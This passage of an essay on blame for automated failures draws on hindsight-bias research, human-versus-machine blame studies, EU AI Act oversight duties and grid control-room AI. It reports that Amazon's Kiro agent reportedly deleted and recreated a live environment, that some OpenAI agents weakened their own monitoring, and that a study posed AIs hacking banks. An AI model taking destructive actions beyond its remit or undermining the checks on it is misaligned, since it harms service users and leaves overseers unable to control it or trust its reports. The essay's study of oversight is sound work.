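In the first study, students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that said one of the outcomes had happened. The sentence named a different outcome for each group, so three of the four endings were false. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, people who had read that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than people who had read no ending did. The average difference was 10.8 percentage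 points. For a British victory, it was 23.4 points (57.2 percent against 33.8 percent).

The ending also changed which facts seemed important to readers. The story mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Readers rated the relevance of this detail at about 4.3 out of 7 when they weren't told how the story ended, and 5.8 when they thought the British had won. Similarly, an investigator who knows that a blackout followed could give more weight to a flat line on a control-room chart or a puzzling telephone call.

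Fischhoff then told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated its likelihood 9.2 points higher than people who did not know. In the third experiment, with 94 students, those who knew the outcome guessed how those who did not had answered. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high. This task is the closest to an investigator's job of working out what someone else could have seen at the time.

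On average, reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose the signs in a control room point to a 20 percent chance that the alarms have failed, which is odds of 1 to 4. A reviewer who knows they did fail might put the odds at 1 to 2, or 33 percent. The operator then seems to have ignored a more obvious danger. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*, a philosophy paper that favours a different explanation, describes how this could increase blame. If the harm seems to have been likely all along, the person who caused it no longer seems unlucky.

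Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of such attempts, lists one success and two failures. The success, a 2021 study of 890 people, found an average effect of d = 0.60. (d is a difference in standard deviations; by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant effect. When they pooled all their comparisons, d was 0.12. The two failures have similar titles and report their results in almost the same words, so they may not be independent.

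Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis, so its existence is not in much doubt, but its size in any particular inquiry is uncertain. It is most likely to distort investigators' judgment of the earliest sign an operator should have noticed. The best protection is evidence of what people thought at the time, such as the dispatcher's recorded warnings in New York in 1977.

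### When a person and a machine both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked Americans about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

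If only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study the driver at fault scored about 64 points more than the other. But when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, participants blamed the human more:

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
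| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions of a crash | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions of a crash | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

In the first study, the difference arose because people blamed the machine less when its backup was a person. A machine that was the main driver received a blame score of 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a person, although it had done exactly the same thing.

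Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with car makers. The direction of the effect was consistent, but the difference was smallest in the most representative sample, at 2.6 points out of 100. A difference that small would rarely decide a case by itself.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found the opposite when each car had only one driver. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people blamed the machine more than a human for the same mistake. The two findings are compatible because a fully automated car has no human supervisor to share the blame. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a similar conflict in other research.

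When people assign blame, a party's role seems to matter more than whether it is a human or a machine. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes cases in which a human told an AI system to make money, or an AI system told a human to, and the one given the instruction decided on its own to hack banks. Participants put more blame on whichever one did the hacking.

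### Whether people allow for a supervisor's limits

Franklin and colleagues also found that people blame both human and machine drivers less for mistakes in complex situations. In their second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for a mistake in a simple driving situation and 47 in a complex one.

People seem less willing to allow for the effects of supervising a machine. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues gave each of 250 people one of five stories about a car that had driven itself for a long time and then suddenly asked the driver to take over. The driver failed and the car crashed. The driver had been paying attention in one story, and had been reading news, looking for a podcast or daydreaming in the others.

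Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they still held the driver mainly responsible. They rated the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more than its manufacturer. Participants blamed a driver whose mind had wandered no less than one who had chosen to read the news. They also did not shift blame to the manufacturer when the driver was less able to respond, even though Bainbridge had explained decades earlier why people who monitor a reliable machine lose concentration. However, many people would regard distraction at the wheel as a fault in itself.

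Preliminary results from a medical case suggest that people also overlook differences between supervisory jobs. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, describes an AI system that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. The researchers told 260 people that a nurse had to approve each decision ("in the loop"), could step in when necessary ("on the loop") or had no role once the system was running ("out of the loop"). People rated the nurse's responsibility very similarly in the first two cases and very differently in the third (d above 1.39). This difference was smaller but still substantial for the hospital's IT staff and its board (d above 0.73).

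The first two jobs are very different in practice, and a fair judgement would take that into account. A nurse who has to approve every decision gets a prompt each time and can withhold approval, but one who steps in only when necessary has to notice the mistake first, as FirstEnergy's operators had to when their alarms had stopped.

In a second experiment, with 520 people, the researchers varied whether the system was properly designed for human control. Poor design increased the blame on the IT staff and the board but did not significantly change the blame on the nurse.

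### When nobody can blame the machine

A court cannot make a machine pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign a machine's share of the blame. They gave each of 199 American mock jurors two of four invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors divided fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

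Three jurors started with the same answer, and each changed it differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, the same for all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved all of the AI's share of the blame to the company. The second divided it among the others in proportion to their existing shares. The third reduced the company's share and increased the user's and the victim's.

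Jurors assigned some of the AI's fault to someone other than the company in 71 of 97 answers, or 73 percent, which is a mistake if the company should take all of it. They gave the user or victim more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent, which is a mistake even if spreading the fault proportionally is acceptable. Neither figure measures injustice directly, because whether the company should take all of the AI's blame is debatable, and the researchers wrote two of the four cases so that the company did not contribute to the harm. But jurors blamed the AI most often in the other two cases. The experiment supports part of Elish's argument, since some of a machine's blame can end up with people who merely used it or were harmed by it.

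### How overseers judge themselves

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A support system left six, four, two or one of six possible actions available, depending on the participant's group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The right action was always available in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

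People with only one available action felt much less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. By a standard conversion of the published test statistic, the number of options accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in people's ranked answers. The groups also did not differ significantly in how responsible they held the system's developer, so people with one option did not simply shift responsibility to the developer.

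Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice. But in the last emergency in their study, no available action could have saved the drone, and people with several useless options still felt more responsible than people with one. This is troubling because it suggests that an employer could make overseers feel responsible for a failure by giving them buttons that don't help.

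All these experiments used invented or simulated cases, and most participants were members of the public judging someone else. Jurors are also members of the public, but they hear evidence and deliberate together. Blackout investigators have months to look beyond the person nearest the failure, as they did after the 2011 blackout. The experiments are probably a better guide to early public reactions than to the findings of a long inquiry.

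### The case for personal accountability

Blaming individuals is sometimes justified. People who expect to answer for their mistakes have a reason to check an alarm that has gone silent, follow up an odd telephone call and ask for help. If the company is blamed for every failure, the person with the last chance to prevent one has less reason to try. Fining the company may also have little effect on the people who made the decisions. Some people knowingly risk others' safety, and calling that a system failure is inaccurate and unfair to colleagues who take care.

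Awad and colleagues worry that drivers may learn to leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected if the public tends to blame the machine in some kinds of crash. They also mention suspicions that some judges rely too heavily on risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, because the score reduces their own responsibility if the defendant commits a crime.

The argument about recklessness is convincing. It is plausible that blame makes people careful, but none of these experiments tested that. The drone overseers who felt least responsible made the best decisions, because the system had removed the wrong options. Even a careful operator will fail if there is too little time to act.

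Fear of blame can also lead operators to act less safely. The Task Force warned in 2004 that it may delay load shedding. An operator who expects punishment for a slip may hide it. Fischhoff thought it unfair and self-defeating to condemn people for errors in a fallible system without also improving the system.

### Slips, risky habits and recklessness

Safety specialists in aviation and health care have tried to hold people accountable without these effects through an approach called just culture. It distinguishes between slips, in which people do something they did not intend; risky habits, in which they take a shortcut because they don't recognise the danger or believe it is justified; and recklessness, in which they knowingly take a serious risk without a good reason. The response depends on the type of conduct, not on how much harm followed.

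Suppose a grid company requires operators to run a ten-minute contingency analysis before switching off a line for maintenance. An operator switches off a line when the grid cannot spare it. Another line fails, and 300,000 customers lose power.

| What the operator did | Type of conduct | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the analysis but picked the wrong line from a list of similar names | Slip | Support the operator and change the list |
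| Skipped the analysis, as the whole shift usually did for this line, with the supervisor's knowledge | Risky habit | Retrain the shift and hold the supervisor to account too |
| Ran the analysis, saw the danger and switched off the line anyway to finish work early | Recklessness | Discipline the operator |

The blackout is the same in all three cases, so a company that judged by the damage would treat the three operators alike. Just culture excuses the first operator, but holds that the third deserves discipline even if the other line holds and nobody loses power. In that respect it is stricter than ordinary practice. E.ON's operators in 2006, who relied on experience instead of running the calculation, seem closest to the second operator.

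Other versions are harder to classify. Suppose the operator skipped the analysis as usual, but a colleague had mentioned earlier that a nearby line was out of service. Skipping it was reckless if the operator made the connection, and otherwise a risky habit. Reviewers who know about the blackout will be tempted to assume the operator made the connection. Telling them to ignore the outcome may not help much, judging by Fischhoff's second experiment. The company could instead ask someone who has not heard about the blackout to classify the conduct, using only the records up to the moment of switching.

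Just culture is also less helpful when an operator sees the danger and hesitates. Suppose the operator switched off the line properly, then saw a dangerous overload after the second line failed and spent 20 minutes trying weaker remedies before shedding load. That is close to what happened in New York in 1977. The hesitation was not a slip, nothing suggests it was a habit, and it was not clearly reckless, because the operator was trying to reduce the danger. The company might reasonably retrain the operator or move them to another job without treating the hesitation as misconduct. It would also need to find out whether the operator had ever practised shedding load.

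## Duties placed on people who oversee AI

Just culture mainly concerns how a company should respond after someone makes a mistake. Whether the response is fair also depends on what the company gave that person beforehand. For some AI systems, the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require companies to train the people assigned to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong, and to give these overseers the authority and tools they need.

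### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The oversight rules cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in policing, hiring and infrastructure. They divide the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a grid company buys an AI tool for its control room, the grid company is the deployer and the software company is the provider.

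According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the provider's main oversight duty, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design has to let overseers:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice faults
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
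- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

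Neither article gives the overseer a personal duty. The Act's penalties apply to "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers and others in the supply chain, but not control-room staff. An overseer can still have duties under an employment contract or national law, so someone who ignored a clear warning could lose their job.

Neither article specifies how much time an overseer must have to respond, or how many systems one person may watch. A regulator could argue that oversight without enough time is not "effective", but the company has to judge this first. Awareness of over-reliance is also a weak safeguard, because someone who knows that attention fades after half an hour of watching a quiet screen will still lose attention.

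The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The electricity industry has no equivalent rule, although after the 1977 blackout FERC's staff recommended a second person in Con Edison's control room.

An amendment in July 2026 weakened a more general duty on training. Companies must help their staff learn about AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendment keeps the stronger requirement that overseers of high-risk systems have the necessary competence.

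### When the Act covers AI on the grid

Grid companies do not have to meet these oversight duties yet, because the same amendment postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The annex includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, so this date applies to control-room tools. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the date is 2 August 2028.

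McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the duties don't apply to a high-risk system already in use by 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private grid company could therefore install a tool in 2026, make no significant change to its design, and never have to give its operators the support that Article 26 requires.

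Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk in this area only if it is a safety component, its purpose concerns running the infrastructure, and the government has designated the company using it as a critical entity. To count as a safety component under the draft, the system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm.

The test produces odd results in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a list of draft examples. The list classifies an AI system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability, but not if it detects anomalies and warns the control room of an impending outage, because the system only adds to the operator's options and a false warning would not cause an outage.

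This reasoning covers false warnings but not missing ones. When the alarm software failed in Ohio in 2003, the failure did not directly affect the grid, but the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that no lines had been lost. If operators come to depend on an AI system for warnings, its failure could leave them just as unaware of problems.

The draft also treats human involvement inconsistently. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that under the draft's general principles, having a person involved does not change whether a system is high-risk. Yet the system in one of the electricity examples is exempt partly because a human operator checks the anomalies it finds. That exemption frees the company from the duty to train and support the operator.

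Eurelectric, the European power industry association, wanted a narrow definition. It asked the Commission to leave out supportive algorithms, arguing that a broad interpretation would add compliance work without improving safety. That argument is reasonable for a tool that forecasts demand a day ahead, where separate systems handle safety, but much weaker for one that alerts operators when the grid is in danger.

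The Commission could fix this in its final guidelines. Under the July amendment, which came after the draft, a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. That could cover a warning tool that operators depend on. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### AI already in control rooms

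*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support system in the control room of a transmission grid company. The tool presents several options, with evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one action for the operator to accept or reject. This is meant to use the operator's expertise and keep operators from trusting the tool too much or too little.

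*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an earlier assistant of this kind, adapted from a program trained to run a simulated grid by itself. When the assistant predicts that a line will exceed its limit, it searches for switching actions that would relieve the line and shows the operator their likely effects. The operator then chooses and confirms an action. The designers left the final decision to a person "to preserve human control and accountability."

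It is easier to keep operators accountable for an automated system than to keep them in control of it. An operator who confirms an action is recorded as having made the decision, even if they had no time to check the program's work. Offering several options helps if the operator can tell them apart. But the drone experiment showed that even useless options can make people feel responsible, so a choice on the screen does not prove that the operator had control.

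Automation is sometimes the better choice. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match different degrees of human involvement to different tasks:

| Task | Role of the person |
|---|---|
| Stabilising the grid within milliseconds | None during operation; engineers set limits beforehand |
| Routine running and predicting maintenance needs | Watches and can take over |
| Restoring power after a failure | Must approve each important action |
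| Managing a crisis nobody foresaw | Sets the goals and limits within which the AI works |

The first row fits Spain in 2025, where the final voltage rise was too fast for manual control. The second is harder to justify because it gives people a job that Bainbridge thought they did badly, watching a system that rarely fails. Sharma and Pursiainen recognise that people make worse judgements under stress and that constant AI alerts can overload them. They recommend simulator training and exercises, but they argue for a way to divide the work without testing whether people can do it.

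Grid operators seem to want automation and to worry about it. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (2026). The operators considered automation essential because an increasingly volatile grid needs more active balancing, but they were concerned about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because they had dealt with too many tools and outdated systems. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but their hesitation resembles that of staff in Wyoming in 2025, who had stopped trusting software that failed repeatedly.

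### California's attempt to require approval

California considered a stricter rule than the EU's. Its Senate passed Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 833, which would have required a person to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and approve every action before the system carried it out. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) records that an Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, so it did not become law.

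Even if the bill had passed, it would have had limited effect on the electricity grid, because it applied to state agencies that run, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure, not to private grid companies. It would have required agencies to name at least one trained employee to manage oversight and assess their systems every year. If approving each action would have substantially disrupted a system, the agency could have reviewed the system's actions periodically instead.

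That exception was necessary, but it would have applied where oversight was hardest. A system that acts too quickly for a person to approve each step can also do a lot of damage between reviews, and the bill did not specify how often reviews were required. The cost was also uncertain. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state fire agency, which already had people overseeing its AI tools, could not estimate what that oversight cost.

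### What overseers need

Approving every action works only if the person can judge each one. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise four conditions that Sterz and other researchers had proposed for effective oversight. An overseer is effective only if all four hold:

| Condition | What it means | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Knowing enough to recognise a risk and reduce it | Ohio's operators did not know that their alarms had stopped |
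| Causal power | Having the means to intervene | New York's pool dispatcher could not disconnect Con Edison's customers |
| Self-control | Being in charge of one's own conduct | An operator is exhausted or drunk |
| Fitting intentions | Being motivated to do the job properly | An operator delays load shedding for fear of a lawsuit |

Time affects the first two conditions, though it is not a separate condition itself. A stop button gives an overseer little power if the damage occurs before anyone can press it.

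The conditions describe when oversight works, not when an overseer is at fault. A drunk overseer is at fault for being ineffective, but an exhausted one may be ineffective because the employer scheduled too many night shifts.

Faas and colleagues also watched people try to oversee an AI system. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Each group had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, so a person checking all 82 alone would have had less than 15 seconds for each.

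Many participants tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answers the AI tended to grade wrongly, or to focus on borderline cases. They also wanted a clear explanation of their role, more insight into the AI's decisions, a meaningful part in the work and contact with other overseers. The workshops were small, and the task posed no immediate danger. Still, the results suggest that overseers who know where a system is weak may do a better job if they are required to check the cases it is likely to get wrong, rather than everything.

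### Deciding who watches what

An overseer on shift can't provide all the necessary oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for describing the whole oversight arrangement. It separates the AI's task from the work of overseeing it. For each, a company should identify the people, the technology and the organisation around them, including how much time the overseers have and who is responsible for what. The framework includes a template for recording the answers.

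Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three kinds. Suppose a grid company uses an AI tool that proposes switching actions. An operator provides real-time oversight by rejecting a proposal that would overload a line. Engineers provide systemic oversight by noticing over several weeks that the proposals are getting worse, and correcting the tool. A compliance officer provides the third kind by checking that the company is meeting its legal duties, and can demand changes.

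The distinction would have been useful at RC West, whose software kept failing before the Wyoming outage. An operator on shift could only decide whether to believe the latest warning, but a team responsible for systemic oversight could have treated the repeated failures as a fault to repair.

A written plan also makes it easier to see when a company has given someone responsibility without any real ability to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues identify this as the most serious failure of oversight. But a company can fill in a template without improving anything, so it should also test the plan with timed drills.

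### Overseeing an agent before it acts

Approving each action is less practical with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can use other software. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts a researcher's messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. There would be little point in having the agent if the researcher approved every step, but if she only looked at overall patterns later, she might discover too late that it had revealed unpublished work.

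They propose that people do more of the oversight in advance. The person in charge first sets rules, limits and values for the agent, and says when it must stop and ask. The agent works within these, and afterwards the person inspects its records and improves the instructions. For the correspondence agent, one rule might be to refer any message about unpublished results to the researcher.

Managers already delegate to people in this way, but Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can rely on an employee's training and shared understanding of the job, and can check that understanding in conversation. The person in charge of an AI agent can't rely on either, so they have to spell out more of what matters, in a form that the agent can follow and they can check later.

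Grids have long used a similar approach, in which engineers decide in advance when a relay will disconnect a line and no operator approves the action. This can go wrong when nobody studies the wider effects beforehand, as with the San Onofre scheme in 2011. Operators would not have corrected the scheme's settings by watching it more closely that afternoon.

Baum and colleagues identify four points at which advance oversight can fail: the instructions, their translation into a form the system uses, the agent's compliance, and the later inspection. A failure at each point suggests that a different person or organisation is responsible. If the researcher forgot to mention unpublished results, the problem is in her instructions. If she gave the rule and the agent didn't follow it, the developer may have more to explain.

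They also argue that the person who sets the instructions should have to answer for the outcome even without being at fault, because that person had a chance to take precautions. Answering for an outcome here means explaining one's decisions, which is less than accepting blame. That seems fair for someone who chose the agent and its limits, but less fair for an employee whose company chose both. A company could also easily blur the difference between explaining a failure and being responsible for it.

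### Amazon's outages and "user error"

Two incidents at Amazon show how a company can describe such failures. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarised a Financial Times report on an outage in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make changes. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage.

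Amazon disputed this account. It said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. It also said the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or a manual change. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

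Amazon was right that tighter permissions could have prevented the outage, but that does not show that the engineer was mainly at fault or that the AI was irrelevant. If the permissions were broader than expected, the engineer may not have known what Kiro could do. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and Amazon introduced mandatory peer review only afterwards. An organisation that gives an agent the power to delete a live system should expect that the agent might use it.

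The second case came in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported four serious incidents in a week and described inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. Ars Technica reported in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) that an Amazon briefing note listed among the contributing factors new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established."

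Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. It said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice and the company's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval rules.

This second statement is fairer to the engineer because in it the company admits a weakness in its systems. A similar distinction applied to the technician and the companies in Arizona in 2011. But if an AI agent supplied the wrong advice, it is hard to accept that the cause was unrelated to AI. Whether the engineer should have caught the mistake depends partly on what the agent showed. Someone who opens an old wiki page can often see when it was last updated, but a confident summary may leave that out.

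Amazon's critics relied partly on unnamed employees, and Amazon had an interest in protecting its own product. Neither account is as reliable as a blackout inquiry with public transcripts and timed records. The public record therefore does not establish how much each engineer knew or could have done, though "user error" is clearly an incomplete explanation of both incidents.

### How far the comparison with grids holds

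Grid operators are prepared differently from most people who oversee AI. In North America they need certification, and since 2004 the industry has expected them to train regularly for emergencies. The AI Act requires overseers to be competent but does not prescribe an exam or a number of practice days. The difference in practice may be smaller, since FirstEnergy's certified operators were poorly prepared for an emergency in 2003. A new storm procedure helped Con Edison's staff in September 1977, and employers can also prepare procedures for people who oversee AI.

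A greater difference is that AI agents are harder to predict than grids. Engineers know the physics of a grid well enough to list its lines and power plants and calculate what would happen if each one failed. Nobody can write such a complete list of what an AI agent might do, because it chooses among many possible actions and can meet situations its developers never tested. Its overseer therefore can't be expected to foresee its failures as well as a grid operator with a working contingency analysis can foresee the grid's.

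Known physics did not always help grid operators, though. The Imperial Irrigation District had the wrong data in 2011, and Spain's voltage limits hid the danger in 2025. Like people who oversee AI, grid operators have worked with systems that surprised them, so their experience is more relevant to AI than the known physics would suggest.

The number of systems each person oversees also matters. If one overseer watches ten agents that each take 40 actions an hour, reviewing every action would leave nine seconds for each, without a break. A grid operator also faces thousands of measurements, but alarms flag the important ones, and most of the equipment does not make plans. Adding agents without adding people or better alarms reduces the time for each decision, even if every agent works as well as before.

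FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped by accident, but in October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them. If an agent can do this, its overseer has less reason to trust a screen that looks normal, and the employer has to make sure that the agent can't interfere with the checks. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act, calls, where appropriate, for built-in limits that a system can't override.

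A company can often pause an AI agent, restrict its permissions or make it wait before an irreversible step, whereas nobody can pause a grid while an operator thinks. If an overseer has too little time, it is often because the company chose to let the agent work that fast. The comparison with grids is closest for AI that controls physical equipment in real time, and weakest for office work that can wait until the next morning.

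### Whether companies would gain by withholding the means

If overseers are at fault only when they had the means to act, a company might provide fewer of those means. It could spend less on staff, training and monitoring, and after an accident point out that the overseer had no realistic chance of preventing it, leaving nobody to blame.

The deployer has a duty as well as the overseer. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to appoint competent overseers and give them authority and support, so a company that shows its overseer lacked any of these has admitted its own breach. The settlements after the 2011 blackout likewise penalised organisations, not the people on shift.

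A duty on the company still has little force if regulators rarely discover breaches. Suppose a company saves €400,000 a year by employing four fewer overseers than it needs. If a regulator has a 10 percent chance of finding out in any year, the fine must exceed €4 million before the company expects to lose money by understaffing. If regular inspections raise the chance to 50 percent, a fine above €800,000 is enough. The calculation leaves out the cost of an accident, but it shows why regular inspections matter as much as large fines.

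The company also holds most of the evidence. An overseer may be unable to prove that the alarms were poor or that they got no training, particularly after losing access to the company's computers. It would be fairer to make the company show that the overseer had what they needed, using logs, staffing records and timed drills. A company would then not benefit from failing to keep these records. Six months of logs may not be enough, because some faults, such as PacifiCorp's missing voltage alarms, last for years.

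Overseers could exploit the rule too, by avoiding information that would oblige them to act. They should therefore still have a duty to ask obvious questions and report missing tools. What FirstEnergy's staff knew about earlier alarm failures, for example, was useful only if it reached someone who could fix the problem. An overseer who reports a danger has done part of their job even if the company ignores the warning. However, the duty is fair only if the company can't punish them for reporting.

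The objection remains strong where the law does not require the company to provide the means of oversight. If the EU guidelines class a grid tool as merely supportive, an operator could be responsible for checking its warnings while Article 26 requires nothing of the company. Excusing the operator would then be fair, but it would give the company no reason to improve the tool.
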